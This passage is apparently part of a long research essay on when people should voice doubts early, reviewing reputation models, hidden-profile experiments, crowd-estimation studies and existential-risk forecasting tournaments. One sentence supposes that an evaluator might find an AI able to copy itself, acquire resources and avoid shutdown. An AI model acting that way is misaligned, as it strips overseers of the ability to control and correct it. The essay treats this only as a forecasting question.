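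If the adviser recommends controls and turns out to be right, the official's confidence in her honesty still drops from 90 to 88 per cent, because an honest adviser would have given that advice 80 per cent of the time and a zealot every time. If she turns out to be wrong, it drops to 64 per cent. If she recommends against controls, it rises to 100 per cent, because a zealot would never do that. These figures assume that an honest adviser reports what she finds, but Morris proved more generally that, in any outcome where the official learns something from the advice, a recommendation that fits the suspected bias lowers the official's trust in the adviser, even when it is correct.

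Even if she isn't vain, she has reason to mind losing the official's trust, because it weakens her later advice. At 90 per cent trust, her recommendation moves the official's estimate that controls are necessary from 50 to about 75 per cent, but at 64 per cent trust it moves it only to 64. She may therefore hold back a true warning now so that the official will listen to her on the next question. If she cares enough about future decisions, the official learns nothing from what she says now. Effective altruists who supported strong regulation but felt unable to say so may have reasoned like this, if the story about them is true. An adviser whom the official suspects of working for the industry has the opposite incentive, and may exaggerate.

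In Morris's model, reputations also have benefits. The zealot has to sound moderate to stay credible, and the official learns whom to trust. Any of these effects, good or bad, can outweigh the others. Morris also described a harmless kind of shading, in which speakers choose milder words but listeners know how to interpret them. If every scientist who means "likely" writes "possible", readers who know the custom lose nothing. Colleagues often know it, but most voters don't, so they can't translate the wording, just as they can't work out how many experts have stayed silent.

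### When sharing early leads a group astray

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes a hypothetical case in which people do worse because they share what they know. Four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each works on the treatment she thinks more promising, so only the last two try the new one. It is in fact better, but both get slightly discouraging results, which happens 16 per cent of the time. After all four share their results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. They all then work on the old treatment, and because they learn nothing about the new one that way, they never discover their mistake.

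If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56 per cent and run another trial. Zollman simulated larger groups and found the same pattern. When everyone saw everyone's results, groups settled much faster but chose the worse treatment more often than when each researcher heard from only two neighbours.

This is a bigger problem for blurting than the usual complaint about noise, because the researchers already share evidence rather than verdicts, which is the remedy for cascades. In the cascade model, the charity's advisers had their impressions whatever anyone else said, but Zollman's researchers stop producing evidence about an option once they stop thinking it is promising.

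*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of numbers. In the original, the better option succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 per cent, which made them extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of sharing less fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups that shared everything found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while groups whose members heard only from two neighbours always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

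Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sharing less can help when the group is small, each round brings little data and the options are nearly equal. They thought it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. Researchers could instead share everything and demand more evidence before dropping an option, or some of them could stubbornly keep testing the less popular one. Someone can say early that an option looks unpromising and still continue to test it.

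Later work mostly supports separating what people say from what they work on. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) found that cutting communication was only one of several ways to stop a group settling too soon. Others included larger communities and stronger initial beliefs. Gains in accuracy often used a lot of resources. In *Group problem solving* (2024), Jonard and colleagues suggested dividing a community into partly isolated groups, so that each can pursue its own idea for a while and good ideas still spread.

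Keeping quiet to fit in can hurt group learning. In the simulations of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), researchers can see one another's evidence but also tend to conform. Except in special cases, conformity made these communities worse at learning, and a large part of a community could hold accurate beliefs and still act against them.

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, give a reason to share how strongly you favour each theory, as well as what you expect to observe if it is true. Their simulated researchers chose between the phlogiston theory, on which burning things release a substance and should get lighter, and the oxygen theory, on which they take one up and should get heavier. Eight researchers measured the change in weight, and eight measured the gas that the fire consumed, for which both theories gave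 the same prediction. When the researchers shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, those measuring weight came to favour oxygen, but those measuring gas favoured phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

So a researcher who has come to doubt the framework in which her colleagues work should say so, and say how strongly she doubts it. If she only discusses questions within the framework, people who haven't seen her evidence may never change their minds. The cascade model implies that she should also say how much of her confidence comes from her own evidence.

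### How well the models fit existential risk

Research on preventing an AI catastrophe has some of the features that make Zollman's problem likely. The field was small for much of its history, and its members have often had to choose between approaches with little data about which would work. If they blurt their doubts about an unfashionable approach and everyone abandons it, they may not find out that it was the right one. But if they expect to need an answer within a few years, a method that takes a hundred times as many rounds to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy is no use to them.

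Cascade models fit the question of whether a catastrophe will happen better than Zollman's model does, because people in cascade models choose without seeing any outcomes, and nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction. Researchers can run repeated trials on smaller questions, such as whether a method for detecting deception in today's AI systems works, so Zollman's model may be the better guide for those.

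All the figures for the charity assumed that the advisers formed their impressions independently. But people who worry about existential risk have often read the same few books and talked to the same people. Suppose the 15 advisers have only five sources, with three advisers repeating the view of each source. The majority of their written notes is then right 79 per cent of the time instead of 91 per cent. Asking them in turn also does worse than before, giving the right answer roughly three times in four, so collecting private impressions still helps, but much less. Someone who blurts out a doubt is more useful if they add that it came from an essay their listeners have also read.

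The models also assume that a private signal points towards the truth, whereas a newcomer's objections are usually wrong. Her objections are still evidence unless she objects to sound and unsound arguments equally often. Suppose she objects to 60 per cent of unsound arguments and 30 per cent of sound ones. If 1 argument in 20 is unsound, about 90 per cent of her objections are mistaken, but each one doubles the odds that the argument is unsound, which is as much as an adviser's impression moved the odds on the house. None of these models includes the time her colleagues spend listening to her.

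People who warn the public lose more trust when feedback is rare. In Morris's model, the official eventually sees whether controls were necessary, so an honest adviser who gave a correct warning lost only two points of trust. If the official never finds out, the same warning lowers his trust in her from 90 to 82 per cent, because he cannot credit her for being right. An expert who warns of a catastrophe that may be decades away, or that her warning may help prevent, has to expect the larger loss.

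## What happens in experiments when people state their views early?

In the models of group learning, people fail to share what they know because they have a reputation to protect or because listeners hear only their conclusions. Laboratory groups often fail to share it too, even though their members are strangers who can say whatever they like and gain nothing by keeping quiet.

In some experiments, psychologists give group members different facts and ask them to agree on a choice. In others, they ask people for a numerical estimate before and after they learn what others think. These experiments vary what people hear before they make up their minds and whether anyone disagrees. They provide only indirect evidence about blurting, because they don't compare people who voice a doubt at once with people who wait a month.

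### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose three people have to choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally important. Everyone knows the four facts for B and the same one fact for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
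| Member Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Member Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A |

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) used an example to explain why they expected discussion to fail. Together, the group members have seven facts favoring A and four favoring B, but each member knows only three of the facts for A and all four for B, so each prefers B. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the right answer appears only if members pool facts that each holds alone.

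A fact that three people know has three chances of being mentioned. If each person mentions any given fact she knows 40 per cent of the time, the group will hear a shared fact with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent, but an unshared one with probability 40 per cent. On average the discussion will then include 0.78 + 6 × 0.4 = 3.2 facts for A and 4 × 0.78 = 3.1 for B, so A's lead of seven facts to four almost disappears. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and here everyone starts out preferring B.

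Stasser and Titus asked 228 students at Miami University, in groups of four, to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. One candidate had eight good points and each of the others had four. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member read only two of his good points but all four of his bad ones. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose him, although the experimenters had warned the students that other members might know things they didn't. When the facts each member read favoured the same rival, support for that rival rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. All seven groups that chose the best candidate despite the missing information had at least two members who favoured him from the start.

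Many experimenters have since found the same thing. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew, a gap of two standard deviations. Decisions were better when members mentioned a larger share of the unshared facts, and this mattered more than the share of the conversation spent on them.

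Discussing what everyone already knows doesn't seem to help groups choose well. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they chose.

This is good evidence for saying things that colleagues may not know. Stuart Buck's unease about FTX's lawyer was an example, at least for the many effective altruists who had never looked into the company's staff. It's weaker evidence for voicing an objection that everyone thinks of, since a group will probably hear it anyway unless everyone is afraid to raise it.

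### Stating a fact and stating a preference

Experiments suggest that stating a preference early can make a group worse at using the facts it has. For example, an adviser discussing a country house might start by saying that she wouldn't buy it, which tells her colleagues only where she stands. If she said instead that the running costs look too high, they could check that.

*Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments. In the first three, participants read some of the facts about several job candidates. The experimenters then gave some participants invented preferences, which they attributed to the other members of the group, and told the rest nothing. Afterwards everyone received the facts the other members had, so they all had enough information to identify the best candidate. Participants who had heard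 preferences were less likely to identify that candidate, and they paid less attention to the new facts. Hearing preferences did harm even when one of them was for the best candidate.

The fourth experiment used real conversations. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes how 180 students met in 60 groups of three to choose among three job candidates, and groups that began by exchanging preferences did much worse. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90 per cent of group discussions start that way.

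*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, which Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had published four years earlier (2006), seems to support the opposite advice. They asked groups of three students to hire a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others. The experimenters privately asked each student for a preference, then used the answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

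| Members of the group | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Had all read every fact | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

The result in the last row isn't surprising, because a member who starts with the right answer can argue for it. The third row is more interesting, because nobody in those groups began with the right answer and they still found it more often than groups that agreed. One dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. Groups with any disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. One group whose members agreed chose its candidate without mentioning any facts.

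Among groups in which everyone started out wrong, 12 of the 46 whose members disagreed hired the right pilot, compared with 2 of the 28 whose members agreed. The difference is only just statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the groups that disagreed still hired the wrong pilot. Stasser and Titus had looked for a similar benefit in 1985 and found none, but they had tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, which is less reliable than choosing people who actually disagree.

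Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. In 2010, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt compared people who heard others' preferences with people who heard none. In the 2006 study, all the groups could state their preferences, and the experimenters compared groups whose members disagreed with groups whose members agreed. People who learn what others prefer pay less attention to the facts. But when preferences differ, members have to defend them, which brings out more of the facts, whereas a group that already agrees can stop talking at once.

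Disagreement probably undoes only part of the harm, since an early preference for the right candidate didn't protect people in the 2010 experiments. Being in the majority may also make people worse listeners. In another study, Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and their co-authors found that majority members were more likely than minority members to judge new facts by whether they fitted their own preference, and less likely to solve the hidden profile.

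A newcomer who doubts the third step of an argument may therefore do better to explain her doubt before giving her probability. Her colleagues can then examine the step before they know how far she disagrees, whereas if she opens with "I give this 30 per cent", she has announced a preference and they may listen less carefully to what follows. But if a respected researcher has already announced 90 per cent and everyone is nodding, the group has already heard a preference, and open disagreement may get them to discuss the evidence.

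### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A group whose members all agree could appoint a devil's advocate to disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who faced a devil's advocate with people who faced someone who really held the minority view. Some of those facing an advocate knew that she believed the position she was defending, some knew that she didn't, and some didn't know her opinion. The sincere dissenter helped more than any of the three kinds of advocate, as measured by the number and quality of solutions people came up with.

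A devil's advocate did less good than a sincere dissenter even when people knew she believed what she was saying. Perhaps listeners treat an assigned argument as an exercise they can complete without asking whether they are wrong. Similarly, in an earlier study, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. The groups tended to look for information supporting the option they already favoured. Putting people who disagreed in the same group did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate, apparently in part because it affected how confident members were.

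Having a devil's advocate can still be better than having no critic. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with one made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. The paper adds that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden facts are harder to bring out. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment in group decision making* (2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members disagreed and they also had a devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore be more useful for getting real dissenters to press their case than as a substitute for them.

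These experiments support the requirement that blurting be sincere. They give less reason to think that a group can produce useful doubts on demand. If nobody in a field doubts its main assumption, requiring everyone to blurt won't create a dissenter, and the group may have to recruit one from outside.

### What happens to estimates

Many questions about existential risk call for a number, such as the chance of a catastrophe this century. Groups can often produce a good estimate by averaging their members' guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. If people see one another's guesses before making their own, the errors may no longer cancel out.

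In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students sat in cubicles, in sessions of 12. They answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between answers they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. Seeing the others' answers made the estimates much more alike and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group significantly more accurate.

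The arithmetic of averages shows how this can happen. If we measure errors as squared distances,

error of the group's average = average error of its members − spread of their guesses around the average.

Suppose the true figure is 100 and three people guess 50, 80 and 110. Their average guess is 80, so the group's squared error is 400. The members' squared errors average 1,000, and the variance of their guesses is 600. If they share their guesses and each person moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 65, 80 and 95. The members' average squared error falls to 550, so their individual guesses are more accurate on average. But the variance falls to 150, and the group's squared error is still 400. An official who asks them for advice now hears a range of 65 to 95, which excludes the true figure, although the original range of 50 to 110 included it.

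If the best guesser had stuck with 110 while the person who said 50 moved to 65, the group's average would have risen to 85, which is closer to the truth.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, put people into online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. Participants answered alone, then revised twice after seeing their neighbours' answers, while a control group revised without seeing any. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's average improved, because the more accurate people changed their answers less and drew the others towards them. When one person was at the centre and everyone saw that person's answer, influence made the groups less accurate. Such a group improves only if the central person happens to move its average towards the correct answer.

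### Estimate, talk, estimate

Some groups combine private estimates with discussion in a procedure called estimate, talk, estimate. Each person writes down an estimate alone, the group discusses the question, and then each person privately writes down a second estimate. The group's answer is the average of the second estimates. Everyone has to form a view before hearing anyone else's, and can later change it without announcing the change.

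Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, compared this procedure with one in which people saw only each other's numbers. They recruited 4,000 people online and put them in 200 groups of 20. Half of the groups chatted for three minutes between estimates, and the other half revised their numbers several times after seeing the other members' numbers. The average estimate moved closer to the truth in 54 per cent of the groups that chatted and 45 per cent of those that exchanged numbers. Neither figure is clearly different from 50 per cent, so this larger test did not clearly support the 2017 finding that exchanging numbers reliably helps.

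Discussion helped more often when most people's first estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth. Suppose four people guess 20, 30, 40 and 110, for an average of 50. If the truth is 35, three of the four guesses are below the average, as the truth is, so a dominant speaker picked at random would pull the group towards the truth three times in four. If the truth is 80, that falls to one time in four. In the experiment, discussion improved the average in 69 per cent of groups when the majority was on the same side as the truth and in 40 per cent when it was not. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed data from 2,885 people and likewise concluded that one can't predict the effect of influence from the shape of a network without also knowing how the first estimates are distributed.

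Becker and colleagues also counted how many messages each person sent. Groups were more likely to improve if their most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the correct answer, which suggests that talkative people swayed the others. But talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, if at all. Some people blurt much more readily than others, and if only they respond when a group encourages blurting, the group will move towards their views without gaining knowledge. Recording everyone's first estimate at least shows how far the talkative people moved the group.

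Small, separate discussions have a better record. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. Then they formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

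The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. People's second answers to the questions they had discussed also had 31 per cent smaller errors. On the questions they hadn't discussed, averaging the second answers cut the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants reported that they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and had relied much less on averaging their numbers.

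This does not necessarily conflict with the result from the groups of 20, because Navajas and colleagues also found that one group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates. The large gain came from combining several groups. Discussion made estimates within a group more alike but pushed different groups' estimates further apart, so the groups made different mistakes, which partly cancelled. The average of five second estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first estimates. A research field might get the same benefit if several teams discussed a question separately before comparing answers, but would lose it if everyone joined one large thread on the Forum.

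In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of three or four people judged AI systems' arguments in debates. The paper justifies this panel size partly with evidence that groups this small can already benefit from pooling their judgements.

Discussion is riskier when a question has an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, groups whose members saw one another's answers went wrong easily on such questions, even though anyone could have worked out the right answer by logic. The experimenters rewarded people for admitting when they were unsure. People who admitted uncertainty at the start learned more from the others than those who began with a confident wrong answer. Someone who blurts "I'm not sure this follows" may therefore help herself as well as the group, since she has no wrong answer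 to defend.

### What tasks with known answers leave out

In every hidden-profile experiment, the designer knows which candidate is best and arranges the facts so that pooling them reveals it. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues showed 71 other students all the facts about the pilots, 87 per cent picked the same pilot. People who work on existential risk often know the same arguments and published evidence but still disagree widely about the danger, and sharing more facts may not settle a disagreement about how to weigh them.

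Stasser and Titus noted that the "best" candidate was only the one best supported by the facts the group had. If those facts are one-sided, pooling them can make a group more confident in a mistake. AI researchers who have all worked on similar systems could share everything they know and still be wrong about a new kind of system.

The designers also made sure that the facts known to one person were true, relevant and favourable to the right choice, whereas a newcomer's private doubt may be none of these. Nobody in the experiments had to read 20 mistaken objections to find the useful one, so the results can't show whether blurting is worth the time it takes readers. The results also don't show how often real groups face a hidden profile. If the facts known to one person favour the same option as the facts known to everyone, a group will usually choose well whether or not anyone speaks up.

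Laboratory groups also meet once, usually for less than an hour, and their members have no careers at stake. Becker and colleagues thought that status and established habits might give some people even more influence in a real organisation than talkativeness gave some people among anonymous strangers. If so, an early verdict from a research director could do more damage than an early preference from a fellow student did. But a real group can return to a question a month later, after someone has found a fact that nobody had at the first meeting.

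Averages are least reliable when the whole group might share an error. People in the Navajas experiment had all seen tall buildings, and their guesses of the Eiffel Tower's height could be too high or too low. Experts have no past human extinction to learn from, so they may all misjudge its probability in the same direction, and talking in separate groups won't cancel an error that every group makes. Forecasting tournaments are closer to the real problem because they ask about events that haven't happened yet.

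## Has open argument improved estimates of catastrophic risk?

Two forecasters who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and 25 per cent might argue until they converge on 13 per cent. If either was right at the start, that person's forecast would now be worse. They might instead keep their figures and work out which assumption divides them. Neither forecast would become more accurate, but other people would know what to investigate.

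### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get people who disagreed about existential risk to persuade one another. The 169 participants estimated the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). They included 80 experts, 32 of them on AI, and 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments at predicting events such as foreign elections.

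Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts privately. Experts then discussed their forecasts in teams with other experts, superforecasters did so with other superforecasters, and everyone could revise. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their figures, and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners received cash.

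The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about the year 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The more accurate those predictions were, the higher they scored.

By the end, the median forecasts for 2100 were as follows. The experts' figures for a single risk come from specialists in that risk.

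| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |

Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The groups disagreed most about AI. They agreed almost exactly about natural causes such as asteroids, which have left a long record, so the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything.

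Debate moved the two groups very little. At the start, the AI experts had privately put the chance of extinction from AI at 6 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.5 per cent. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which took them further from the experts. Karger didn't put much weight even on this narrowing, since AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time. The tournament had no comparable group that revised its forecasts without debating, so nobody can say how much of the change came from argument.

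Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They found this less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when their forecasts can't soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

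Some of the arguments that Karger read made no progress because they were about whether to defer to an authority. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimate of the risk, and a superforecaster would answer that this was one man's opinion, not evidence. Arguments went better when someone pointed out a fact that the other person had overlooked. That fits the laboratory finding that sharing facts helps a group more than sharing preferences.

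Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, felt that the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He thought people were underrating AI and said so sincerely and early, but without evidence that his listeners could check. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought they were hearing the usual hype. He had forgotten that intelligent people considered the recent advances mostly hype, and he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that a machine could understand causes, whom he referred to the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl.

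McCluskey's account also influenced the blogger Scott Alexander, who was not in the tournament. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Alexander wondered whether to give up his own 33 per cent estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. He lowered it to 20–25 per cent, and might have gone lower if McCluskey hadn't reported arguments from the other side that Alexander thought were bad. As a compromise, he considered acting on the experts' view while still telling people his own, so that they wouldn't count the same opinions twice.

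### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

The tournament may have failed because people didn't engage with each other enough. Several participants said afterwards that comment threads were inadequate, or that their effort had run out by the time the two sides met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a second attempt, in April and May 2023, in which 22 people discussed only AI.

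The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

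| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI since OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. By then each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

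The institute had asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. But they thought it only about 1 per cent likely, and a consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is what they would believe after a negative answer,

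0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1, so *x* is about 0.09 per cent.

They expected a negative answer, which would hardly change their estimates. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, resolving the crux would narrow the gap by an average of only 1.2 points.

The worried and sceptical participants learned a good deal about why they differed. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. One sceptic thought that governments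 should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance.

The two groups also had different standards of evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and was more willing to follow such arguments to their conclusions. Repeating the theory more bluntly will probably not persuade the sceptics, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds.

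An official could use these findings to choose a policy without knowing which group is right. The findings hardly help someone who needs a single probability, even though 22 people spent about 1,200 hours on it.

### Whose forecasts came true?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions made in 2022. Both groups, especially the superforecasters, had expected much slower progress in AI.

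| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

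The experts did worse on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual didn't beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, though it didn't beat a rule that extends the current trend.

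The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. Such a correlation would have been a reason to give the accurate forecasters' views on extinction extra weight. Without one, the experts' better record on AI is little reason to prefer their estimate of 3 per cent to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

Since then, AI has continued to progress faster than most forecasts predicted. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months or so, including his own, with events up to October 2026. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025 the institute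 began surveying a panel of experts and superforecasters every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The outliers who expected very fast progress have predicted AI's abilities better than the consensus. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined, and AI has developed at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed the scenario described. Heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September.

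The consensus has had successes too. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and they have been right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses an open survey about AI progress during 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

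Most people erred in the same direction on AI, so taking the median didn't cancel their errors. This is a reason for groups to record unusual forecasts and the reasoning behind them, instead of publishing only the median. It isn't a reason to follow outliers in general, because someone in 2022 could just as easily have followed the ones who expected AI to stall. McCluskey's teammates had been told, correctly, that they were underestimating AI, and most of them didn't change their minds.

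Events seem to have done more than debate to bring the experts and superforecasters closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how panel members rated AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. In mid-2025 the experts averaged 7.86 and the superforecasters 7.50. In spring 2026 the same people averaged 8.06 and 7.89, so the gap had halved in nine months, though the groups may still disagree about how dangerous AI is. On some questions, both groups still expected progress to be too slow. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

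Open criticism has also corrected how the Forecasting Research Institute reported its panel's answers. One question asked members to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI's progress, but the institute presented the answers as ordinary forecasts of that progress. After readers objected on the Forum, the institute revised its report and announcement, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*. The revisions clarified what the numbers meant without changing anyone's forecast.

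### What AI researchers say anonymously

Only people willing to spend months on forecasting enter a tournament like the one in 2022, where about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup. Anonymous surveys reach far more researchers, who can answer without risking their reputations. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question specified that people had failed to control the AI. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many prominent AI scientists had signed a public statement about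 extinction risk in May 2023, and the survey suggests that many less famous researchers were worried too.

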